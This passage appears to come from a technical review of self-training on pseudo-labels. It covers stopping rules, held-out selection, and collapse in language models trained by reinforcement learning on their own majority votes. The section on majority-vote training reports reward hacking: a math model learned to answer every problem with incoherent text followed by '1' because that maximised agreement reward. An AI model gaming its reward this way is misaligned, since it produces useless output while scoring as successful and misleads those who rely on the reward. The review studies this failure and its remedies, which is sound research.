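If all directions are equally strong (*s* = 1), the curve has no turning point. With τ = 1, the risk falls in every round if the noise variance is more than half of $r^2$, and rises in every round if it is less. When the signal and noise are both 1, the risk goes from 1.5 to 1.25 to 1.125 and approaches 1, which is also the risk of always predicting zero. The risk falls because the model is gradually discarding everything it learned, most of which was noise.

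When the signal is spread over several directions, each has its own survival factor. After two rounds, a direction of strength 25 keeps 89% of its signal, while one of strength 2 keeps 30%. The average can therefore improve while the model loses its weaker features.

### A decline that contamination did not cause

In this theory, the average squared error of a round's pseudo-labels equals the risk of the model that produced them, because the new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Round three in the table trains on the most accurate pseudo-labels of the run, with an error of 0.616, but still produces a worse model than round two. The pseudo-labels get worse only in the next round, when that model becomes the teacher.

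A falling accuracy curve is weak evidence of contamination on its own. Accumulated label errors could explain the decline of Liu and colleagues' heart-scan networks, but some loss at each transfer from teacher to student could explain it equally well. Auditing each batch of labels can help separate the two explanations. If the labels were as accurate as before when the model first got worse, the training is probably the cause. Better filtering removes wrong labels, but forgotten signal has to be recovered from another source, such as the seed set.

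The theory assumes that the first model's errors are random noise, which repeated fitting removes. A systematic error along the strong direction would survive as well as the signal does, because the projection affects both equally. After two rounds, 92% of such an error would remain. The early improvement in Wu and colleagues' model is therefore no reason to expect more rounds to correct a mistake like labeling young starlings as blackbirds.

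Wu and colleagues looked for the same curve in a deep network by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The first network trained on 10,000 images, with 40% of the labels randomly corrupted. Each later network started from scratch and trained on 10,000 new images labelled by the previous network. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% label noise, it fell in every round. This fits the theory, which predicts that the best round comes later when there is more noise. But the run ended after four rounds, by which point it had used the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so the error might have risen if there had been more data to continue.

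The experiment reproduces the shape of the curve in a setting where the derivation does not apply, though the rise is only 1.4 points. It doesn't show that the deep network lost signal in the same way.

The conference version of the paper, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, calls this procedure self-distillation and describes it as a special case of self-training. Most of the methods described earlier have something self-distillation lacks, such as a seed set that stays in the training data, a filter, or a pool that keeps old labels.

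### Many small updates

Forgetting does not always increase with more rounds. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analyses a classifier that uses a flat boundary to separate two spherical clouds of points. As in Wu and colleagues' model, each round uses a new batch of unlabelled points, and the labelled examples train only the first classifier. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Takahashi chooses the training settings to suit the planned number of rounds, so a 16-round run is not a two-round run with more rounds added.

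With few rounds, the best strategy is the familiar one of changing the classifier a lot in each round and training it on confident predictions, whose soft labels are close to hard ones. Discarding low-confidence predictions helps most when the first classifier is poor and the unlabelled batches are large.

With many rounds, the best strategy is to change the classifier only slightly each time, using soft labels and a very weak penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, the student could copy its teacher, and a weak penalty moves it slightly away from that copy. Takahashi argues that these small steps extract information from the new points while adding almost no noise, and gradually turn the boundary towards the best direction. Filtering by confidence matters much less with this strategy.

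If the two classes are equally common and the batches are moderately large, the final classifier is nearly as accurate as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels. Below a certain batch size, the results become extremely poor. This dependence on batch size helps reconcile the two theories, because in Wu and colleagues' model a batch is always too small to determine all the weights, so every round loses signal. How much signal the model loses in each round matters more than the number of rounds.

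Takahashi used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. One of its steps has no rigorous proof, but the predictions agreed well with simulations.

When one class is much rarer than the other, self-training still improves on the first classifier but remains clearly worse than training with true labels. The classifier's weight vector *w* sets the direction of the boundary, and its bias *B* shifts the boundary from the midpoint between the two classes by a distance of $|B|/\lVert w\rVert$. Over many rounds, the weights can become very large relative to the bias, so this distance shrinks and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint.

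For example, suppose the clouds have centres at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and only 10% of the points belong to the cloud at +1. The best boundary is at 0.62, where 4.4% of points fall on the wrong side. At the midpoint, the error is 9.1% even though the boundary has the right direction, and nearly half the points assigned to the rare class belong to the common one. This drift enlarges the rare class, whereas confidence filters tend to shrink it.

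Takahashi proposes two changes for this case. One keeps the bias that the first classifier learned from true labels. The other starts with soft labels and gradually makes them harder. According to the equations, together they bring self-training close to the accuracy of training with true labels, even when the classes are very unequal in size. Keeping the original bias makes sense only if the unlabelled data have about the same class proportions as the seed set, as they do in these calculations.

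### Why a fixed number of rounds does not transfer

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. It needs no measurements, but the best number differs between tasks.

In *Noisy Self-Training with Synthetic Queries for Dense Retrieval*, Jiang, Drummond and Cohn (2023) trained a search model to find passages that answer a query. A generator produced artificial queries for the passages, and the teacher scored how well passages matched each query. The student learned from those soft scores, with words in its input shuffled, deleted or hidden, and then became the next teacher.

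The table shows the model's search scores after zero, one and two rounds. BEIR is a collection of 18 search datasets from different fields, and MS-MARCO is a set of web search questions.

| Rounds | BEIR average | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9 | 37.3 |
| 1 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 45.6 | 39.1 |

One round was best on both. On MS-MARCO, each student also trained on human-labelled pairs at the end of its round, but this didn't prevent the drop.

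The average hides large differences between the BEIR datasets. Six did best after two rounds, eight did best after one, and two did equally well after one or two. The remaining two did best with no self-training. The second round raised the score on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, from 65.1 to 66.7, but lowered it on FEVER, which also involves checking claims, from 72.2 to 70.9. These figures come from the same sequence of models, so no single stopping point would have suited every dataset.

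Jiang and colleagues conjecture that labelling errors accumulated over the rounds. They checked 100 artificial queries by hand and found that 51 did not match the passage from which the generator had written them. For 42 of those 51, the teacher's scores pointed to a better passage. This helps to explain why training on the teacher's scores worked better than trusting the original pairs. It does not show whether the scores became less accurate in the second round, and signal forgetting could also have caused a drop of 0.3 points.

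The peak came later in *PseudoReasoner* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2022), which tested models that judge whether commonsense statements are plausible, for example that a hungry person will want lunch. Noisy Student, one of the methods run for comparison, did best in its third iteration. It scored 72.4 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The same model scored 70.9 without self-training and about 72.1 after one iteration. Stopping after one round, as the search results would suggest, would have given up about 0.3 points. Running the search method for three rounds instead of one might have lowered its score by more than that, because its scores were already falling in the second.

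### Choosing the peak on a held-out set

A better rule is to measure every round's model on held-out examples and keep the best one. Fang and colleagues applied this rule within each training run, scoring the model on validation data every 250 steps and saving a copy whenever it reached a new best. Their validation set held about 6,200 statements judged by people. Two thirds of these came wholly or partly from outside the knowledge bases used for training, so a model that had improved only on familiar material would not have scored well.

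The held-out set has to be large enough to reveal the peak. Suppose two rounds' models differ in accuracy by Δ, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the examples. With *n* held-out examples, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

In the CIFAR-10 test, the error rose 1.4 points from its lowest value. If the lowest-error model and the later one were compared on 500 held-out images, and exactly one of them was right on 10% of those images, the difference in error would have a standard error of 1.4 points, too large to distinguish the rise from chance. Halving the standard error would take about 2,000 images.

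Stopping slightly before or after a small peak also does little harm. In the linear example, stopping one round early or late raises the risk from 0.62 to about 0.70, whereas running for ten rounds raises it to 3.1. A held-out set that can't identify the exact best round may still prevent a large drop in accuracy, such as the collapse of language models trained on their own majority answers.

Stopping at the first decline is risky, since one bad measurement or one unlucky round can end a run too soon. A team can instead continue for a few more rounds and then return to the best model so far. The score used to choose that model will be slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one, so a fair estimate of its accuracy requires separate test data.

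### Estimating the peak from the original noisy labels

Wu and colleagues propose a way to find the best round without a held-out set. It adapts generalised cross-validation, a standard method for estimating a model's error on new data from its errors on the training data.

Training errors are too small because the model has already seen the labels. Let $h_0$ be the average influence of an example's own label on the first model's prediction for that example. Dividing each training error by $1-h_0$ roughly corrects for this influence. Later models never see the original labels directly, but they inherit part of the influence through their teachers. If $h_t$ is the influence that remains after round *t*, the corrected error for example *i* is

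$$\bigl(y_i-\hat y_i^{(t)}\bigr)+\bigl(y_i-\hat y_i^{(0)}\bigr)\frac{h_t}{1-h_0}$$

where $y_i$ is the original noisy label and $\hat y_i^{(t)}$ is the prediction of round *t*'s model. Suppose a label is 2.0, the first model predicts 1.6 and the next predicts 1.2, with $h_0$ = 0.6 and $h_1$ = 0.3. The corrected error is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3/0.4 = 1.1. Averaging the squares of these errors over all the original examples gives the estimate for the round.

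Wu and colleagues prove that, as the data and the number of weights grow together, this estimate approaches the true risk plus the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The noise variance is the same in every round, so it raises the whole curve without changing which round is lowest. In the example above, the estimates would be near 2.07, 1.69, 1.62, 1.71 and 1.91, and round two would still be best. In simulations, the estimate closely followed the true curve.

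If a held-out set's labels contain random errors, the best model still scores highest on average, but by a smaller margin, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis, so finding the accuracy peak takes more held-out examples.

The proof requires fresh inputs in every round, chosen independently of the original labels. An admission filter breaks this condition because it selects inputs using a model trained on those labels. A growing pool also breaks it by reusing old inputs. Wu and colleagues leave both cases to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover most of the self-training methods described earlier.

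The estimate also requires the noise in the original labels to be random. Like any score computed against noisy labels, it would be higher for a model that repeats a systematic mistake in those labels.

### Stopping when spectral entropy falls

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that uses no held-out labels. The task is to identify images from a changed source, such as AI-generated versions of ordinary photographs, using labelled examples of only the originals.

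The method first builds two sets of unlabelled images, one with those most similar to the known originals and a "changed" set with those least similar. In each round, it measures how close each remaining image is to its nearest neighbours in both sets, then adds the clearest cases to each set. Contamination here means original images that enter the "changed" set.

To decide when to stop, the method describes each image by a list of numerical features and measures how the features vary within the changed set. It splits the total variance into independent directions and calculates the share $\lambda_i$ that belongs to each. The spectral entropy is

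$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

*H* is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Self-training stops as soon as *H* falls.

As the set of changed images grows, it should show more kinds of variation, which should raise the entropy. If original images start to enter, the set has two centres. The gap between them adds variance along a single line, which should concentrate the variance and lower the entropy. Gabetni and colleagues state as a lemma that a small enough amount of contamination always lowers the entropy, whatever the shape of the two groups, as long as their centres differ.

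A two-dimensional example contradicts the lemma. Suppose both groups have the same variances and their centres are 4 units apart along one of the two directions. If a share ε of the set is contaminated, the variance along that direction grows by $16\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The table shows the resulting entropy, using natural logarithms.

| Original variances | Direction that contamination inflates | 0% | 5% | 10% |
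|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Either | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| 9 and 1 | Stronger | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| 9 and 1 | Weaker | 0.325 | 0.446 | 0.518 |

In the last row, contamination makes the variances more equal, so the entropy rises until half the set is wrong, when it reaches 0.652. The rule would not stop the run during this rise, and the growing entropy would look like healthy progress.

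The error in the proof is in the step from variances to shares. Adding variance along one line cannot reduce the variance in any direction, and it increases the sum of the largest variances. But the entropy depends on each direction's share of the total variance, and the total also grows. In the last row, the stronger direction still has a variance of 9, but 5% contamination lowers its share from 90% to 84%.

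When the two groups have the same variances and differ along one of the independent directions, a small amount of contamination lowers the entropy only if that direction's share of the variance is above $e^{-H}$. In the uneven example this limit is 72%, so the entropy falls if the groups differ along the direction with 90% of the variance, but not if they differ along the one with 10%. When all directions have equal variances, each share is exactly at the limit. Gabetni and colleagues prove that the entropy still falls in this case, but it does so very slowly at first. At 5% contamination it has dropped by only 0.0025, which would be difficult to detect in real data.

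The entropy also depends on the number of images. A set of *m* images can vary in at most *m* − 1 directions, and the main experiments used 768 features. While the set is small, adding images can therefore raise the entropy by allowing variation in more directions, and this may hide a drop caused by contamination. The rule can also stop too early, because a distinctive new group of correctly chosen images could concentrate the variance just as contamination would.

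The method still performed well on four changed versions of ImageNet. Its average score for separating original from changed images was 98.2, compared with 90.6 for the best competing method that used the same kind of labels. Perhaps contamination tends to inflate strong directions in these features. But the score also depends on the neighbour search and a final classifier, and the lemma does not guarantee that the stopping rule would work with other features.

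### Conditions for a stopping rule to work

A stopping rule depends on a detectable peak in accuracy. Some runs, such as the CIFAR-10 run with 80% noise, have no peak within the available rounds. In others, as on two of the BEIR datasets, the best model is the first one, trained on the seed set alone. The rule should therefore compare students with that first model, not only with one another.

The measure must also stay reliable as the pool becomes contaminated. Held-out examples with true labels work if they cover the kinds of input on which the model may fail. Labels with random errors can also work, but the latest pseudo-labels cannot. Spectral entropy works only for some shapes of data. Audits and quality gates can also signal when to stop.

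Even with a reliable measure, a team has to decide what to average, because the round with the highest average can do badly on a weak class. If the team cares about a rare class, it can set a minimum accuracy for that class and choose the best round that meets it.

Finally, the team needs to have saved the earlier models, because a peak is visible only after the run has passed it. To continue from the chosen round, the team also needs the pool as it was in that round. Otherwise, it would train the restored model on labels from later rounds.

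Stopping does not remove wrong labels already in the pool. In the example with five batches, the pool-value score peaked after round four, when the pool held 430 wrong labels. Stopping there keeps out the 350 wrong labels in the fifth batch but leaves all 430 in place. Going back to round two would still leave 110. The model at the peak has trained on the 430 wrong labels, and so will any later model that uses the same pool.

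Better filtering can also help more than choosing the right stopping point. Fang and colleagues' own method trains its student on pseudo-labels only once. When a large language model supplied the labels, two filters raised the student's score from 72.8 to 74.2. When a model of the student's own type supplied them, the same kind of filtering raised it from 71.8 to 72.3. Both gains were larger than Noisy Student's improvement of roughly 0.3 points between its first iteration and its peak.

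## Language models trained on their own majority votes

A language model that solves mathematics problems has no fixed list of classes to choose from, but it can still label its own training data. It answers each problem many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. This answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt, so the model can learn from it.

Reinforcement learning gives each sampled answer a score, called a reward, and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from comparing the answer with a known solution. When the majority vote serves as the label instead, an answer scores 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't.

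Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times. It answers 12 in fourteen attempts, gives the correct answer, 15, in ten, and gives eight other answers once each. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer, 12, and 0 otherwise. One common method then subtracts the average reward of the other 31 attempts, which leaves 1 − 13/31 = 0.58 for each answer of 12 and 0 − 14/31 = −0.45 for every other answer. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the ten correct solutions less likely. If all 32 answers agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

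He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated votes on one problem lead. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that match the majority, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. If the model trained on one vote until it could gain no more, the share would become

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

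With β = 1, the 44% share in the example would rise to 68%, then 85%, then 94%. Real updates are smaller but tend to move the share in the same direction. In a test on four problems, with 1,024 sampled answers per vote, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose above 98% within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. On a single problem, voting therefore mostly reinforces the model's initial majority answer, which is confirmation bias if that answer is wrong.

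### Labels that last for one step

Training on majority votes keeps no pool in which wrong labels could collect, so it does not strictly fit the earlier definition of contamination. The model produces a new majority label each time a problem appears, and training discards the label after the update, much as FixMatch does. But each batch still has an error rate, the share of problems with a wrong majority answer, and the model keeps what it learned from those errors. The simple feedback model represents this as a pool rebuilt at every step.

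A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. In the example, the eight scattered answers are wrong and correctly score 0, while the other 24 get the wrong reward. If the majority answer had appeared only four times and the correct one once, only five of the 32 rewards would be wrong. Wrong votes therefore produce the fewest wrong rewards when the model's answers are widely scattered.

Fine-tuning on stored answers does create a pool. The model generates solutions, keeps those that agree with the majority, and trains on them as if a person had written them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* notes that such methods have typically stopped after one or a few rounds. The addition study described earlier ran for more rounds, and its model collapsed without a filter, but that model was a small transformer and did not use majority voting. Accuracy barely changed over Sumit and colleagues'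 five rounds of self-training on trivia answers.

### A peak, then the same answer to everything

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* followed majority-vote training from early gains to collapse. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems taken mainly from a website for competition training. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and was then updated once. The study measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems.

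At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run that used the true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level and 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers finally reached. It then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving.

As accuracy collapsed, the share of answers that matched the majority jumped. So did the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. This earns the maximum reward because when all 32 answers are 1, every answer matches the majority.

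The decline began after 400 to 600 steps. At 16 problems per step, that is 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or 37% to 55% of the set. If the run went through the set without repeats, the model had not yet seen any problem twice. In that case, repeated training on the same mislabelled problem cannot explain the decline, so the damage must have spread between problems.

Whether the model collapsed also depended on the training problems. On MATH, an easier set with 12,000 training problems, it collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or over 1,500 steps. When the team trained and tested the model on the same 30 problems from a 2024 competition, it did not collapse. It settled on one answer for nearly every problem, after which the votes provided little further training signal. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

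### Three remedies

The first remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked, using true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) to find the peak. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so any of them would have given a good stopping point. For the search models described earlier, by contrast, the best round varied between datasets.

The second remedy was to take all the labels from a fixed model. The team stored the original model's majority vote on each problem as its label. During training, they rewarded the changing model by comparing its new answers with these stored labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same performance as training with fresh votes.

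This remedy brings back a pool of stored labels, but the labels never change, so the contamination rate can't rise. Contamination becomes ordinary label noise again. The remedy also removes the reward for giving the same answer to every problem, since an answer of 1 now scores only on problems with a stored label of 1. The disadvantage is that the labels can't improve as the model does.

Training on fixed labels can still fail. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, kept each problem's majority vote as its label, and made 1,024 updates from those same answers. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on three test sets fell to zero. This run reused both answers and labels, whereas the stored-label remedy scored new answers at every step. Reusing answers is a likely cause of the collapse, because He and colleagues also saw a collapse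 within 20 steps when they split each batch of answers into many tiny updates.

The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. The team selected them either by how often the original model was right, which requires true answers, or by the size of its majority, which doesn't. Neither version collapsed during three passes through the smaller set, and performance was comparable to training with true answers on all of DAPO. Agreement quickly rose and settled at about 90%, so the model probably had little left to learn from these problems. The team warns that longer training could still cause a collapse. Selecting by majority size also keeps some problems that the model gets confidently wrong, as any confidence filter does.

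### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why accuracy on new problems can rise even if voting on one problem only strengthens the model's first choice. Each update adds up the contributions of many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. One wrong vote therefore has little effect unless other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

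Let $B$ be the number of problems in a batch and ε the share with wrong majority answers. Let $\rho_g$ measure how closely the contributions from true answers align with one another, and $\rho_e$ how closely the errors do. If errors and true contributions are equally large, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from true answers, is

$$R=\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}$$

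The table uses ε = 30% and $\rho_g$ = 0.02, which is close to the alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured for one model.

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e$ = 0) | Aligned errors ($\rho_e$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Larger batches average out unrelated errors, but when errors share a direction, some error remains at any batch size. The same difference between random and structured noise appeared in the earlier experiments on labels.

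Wilson and colleagues deliberately gave wrong rewards to some answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated the cosine between the average update from these rewards and the average update from rewards based on the true answers. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. With about 20% of rewards wrong at random, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. When a rule based on answer length determined which 20% were wrong, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% wrong under that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting gave wrong rewards to 7.5% of answers, and its cosine was 0.997.

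In a more extreme case, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. The model's confidence in those wrong answers rose, but its accuracy on two separate test sets still improved.

Updates from majority votes and from true answers may stop agreeing as training continues, and even if they keep agreeing, they can lead to different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for about 20 steps of 256 problems each. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors in the majority-vote updates had a small component shared across steps, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Their average cosine between steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for updates from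 true answers. The experiments did not cover longer runs, where it would matter a great deal whether this component keeps growing.

### Conflicting results from 2026

Some methods replace the vote with a measure of the model's confidence. The most common is self-certainty, which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) defines as

$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$$

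Here $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words), $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$, and $U$ gives every possible token the same probability. The reward is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each position.

Apart from a constant, this is the quantity that Arazo and colleagues used to measure certainty on wrong predictions. They treated it as a warning sign, but here it is the goal of training, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

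Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested majority voting and self-certainty as rewards with 1,024 training problems. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

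He and colleagues reported less negative results for self-certainty. Of the five label-free rewards they compared, self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Rewards based on entropy trained the model to repeat itself, and one based on the probability of the whole answer trained it to give short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability.

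The two studies differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Rahman and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama models | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training problems | 1,024, filtered so that the model solved each one sometimes but not always | About 17,000, unfiltered |
| Length of training | More than 500 steps | One pass, about 270 steps |
| Passes through the data by the end | More than 30, at 64 problems per step | 1 |

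He and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each reward. With self-certainty as the reward, sampling more varied answers kept the model from converging and lowered its accuracy.

Training length may be the most important difference between the studies. A 270-step run would have ended before the majority-vote collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw after step 500. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer, majority voting also collapsed, after about 1,000 steps. The results may therefore come from different parts of similar curves, but no experiment has varied only the training length using the models and problems from both studies.

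The outcome also depends on the starting model. In majority-voting runs on DAPO by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained on worked solutions stayed stable. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 solutions with explicit reasoning, after which majority voting improved the model. Majority voting did not improve it when the second stage used the same problems without the reasoning.

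He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of a starting model. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training with true answers. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would give. Calculating that share requires the true answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

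Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that the error rate alone doesn't cause the collapse. They replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's most common wrong answers. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. These labels stayed fixed during training, so the model could not raise its reward by changing them. The comparison with voting is imperfect because the team chose the mislabelled problems at random, whereas wrong votes are more common on hard problems.

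### How one answer spreads to every problem

He and colleagues also found that, in runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the smallest set also moved the model much less from its starting point. They suggest that training on a few problems changes only the model's answers to those problems, while training on many changes its general behaviour.

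In October 2026, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It has $N$ problems with two possible answers, A and B. For problem $i$, the log-odds of answering A are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects all problems, with a strength set by λ. For example, $v$ could represent a general bias toward the answer 1.

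When the model takes a vote among three answers, the average push towards its preferred answer is

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of that answer. Suppose half the problems prefer A and half prefer B, all equally strongly. Their pushes on $v$ cancel. Now suppose that chance moves $v$ slightly towards A, so that the first half prefer A with a probability of 65% and the second half prefer B with 60%. The pushes are 0.068 towards A and 0.048 towards B. They no longer cancel, and $v$ moves further towards A.

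The opposite happens with problems on which the model is confident. At 89% for A and 87% for B, the pushes are 0.076 and 0.084, so $v$ moves back. The problems amplify a shared preference when the probability is below about 79% and suppress it when the probability is higher.

Training therefore becomes a race. Each problem grows more confident through its own parameter, which changes only when that problem is in the batch. The shared parameter changes at every step. Adding problems means that each one comes up less often and stays undecided for longer, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Ding estimates the number of problems above which the shared preference wins as

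$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial chance shift, $F(a)$ is the push at the starting confidence $a$, and $F^*$ = 0.096 is the largest push, which occurs at the 79% point. The table shows the result for δ = 0.01.

| Starting probability of the preferred answer | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | About 900 problems | About 220 |
| 73% | About 8,000 problems | About 2,000 |

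Above this number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. The majority-vote reward reaches its maximum, and accuracy falls to the share of problems for which that answer is right.

This account explains why small sets are safer, why the DAPO model ended up answering 1 to everything, and why the easiest problems, on which the model was already confident, delayed the collapse. It can also explain a decline during the first pass through DAPO. The model had not yet trained on many of the problems at that point, so only shared parameters could have changed its answers to them.

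The formula may also connect the DAPO collapse with the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues measured. A shared component too small to matter in the first 20 steps could be the kind of chance shift that later grows. But nobody has measured λ in a full-sized language model, so the formula can't yet predict a safe number of problems for a real run. Because it describes voting, it also doesn't directly explain why self-certainty rewards fail.

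Ding tested the theory in simulations and in a small transformer. In the transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a neural network. Predictions from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk, but they were no more accurate about whether a run would collapse than always predicting collapse. One reason is that the network's internal features changed during training, which weakened a protective effect where growing confidence on one problem also helps similar ones.

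One countermeasure is to reward the model for varying its answers across a batch. Ding found that this stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the instability moved to another pattern shared across problems, and accuracy still fell. Monitoring only how often each answer appears could therefore miss a collapse.

### A teacher that changes slowly

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to let labels improve during training without letting the model set its own target at every step. In one version, the model answers each problem and a reworded copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This makes it harder to earn rewards with an answer that depends on accidental wording. However, a model that answers 1 to everything would still earn the full reward, since both votes would be for 1.

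The second version takes the votes from a separate teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values, with weight α, and the student's, with weight 1 − α. The teacher would be the latest student if α were 0, as in ordinary majority voting, and would never change if α were 1, as in the fixed-label remedy. At α = 0.99, it would take about 69 steps to move halfway to a student that had suddenly changed.

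Zhang and colleagues increase α during training according to

$$\alpha_k=1-\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

where $k$ is the current step and $K$ the total number of steps. The teacher follows the student fastest at the beginning, when majority-vote training usually helps, and by the last step α is 1 and the teacher has stopped changing.

If the student suddenly starts answering 1 to every problem, the teacher's votes still differ between problems, so the student loses reward, which pushes it back toward its earlier behavior. A slow drift is more dangerous because the teacher can drift with the student. Once α is close to 1, any errors the teacher has picked up also stay in its labels.

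The table shows test accuracy (%) for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH with different rewards. The last three columns show accuracy on grade-school problems and two sets of competition problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
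| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Reworded problems | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |

The slowly changing teacher beat ordinary voting by 1.0 to 4.4 points on three of the tests and lost by 1.4 on the fourth. Across all their mathematics tests, Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.3% over other label-free methods, and 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also report that their training curves stayed stable where other methods collapsed. But the scores in the table aren't enough to judge how much protection the teacher provides, because ordinary voting did nearly as well. MATH is also the dataset on which voting had stayed stable for two passes in the earlier experiments.

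The table has no row for labels from a fixed model, which would show whether the teacher needs to change. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On DAPO, fixed labels reached about the same peak performance as fresh votes and were much more stable. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as current votes, produced far less of the update that true answers would give. A slowly changing teacher might recover some of that loss. For a long run without true answers, fixed labels still have an advantage because the student can't change them, while a teacher built from the student can gradually learn the student's mistakes.
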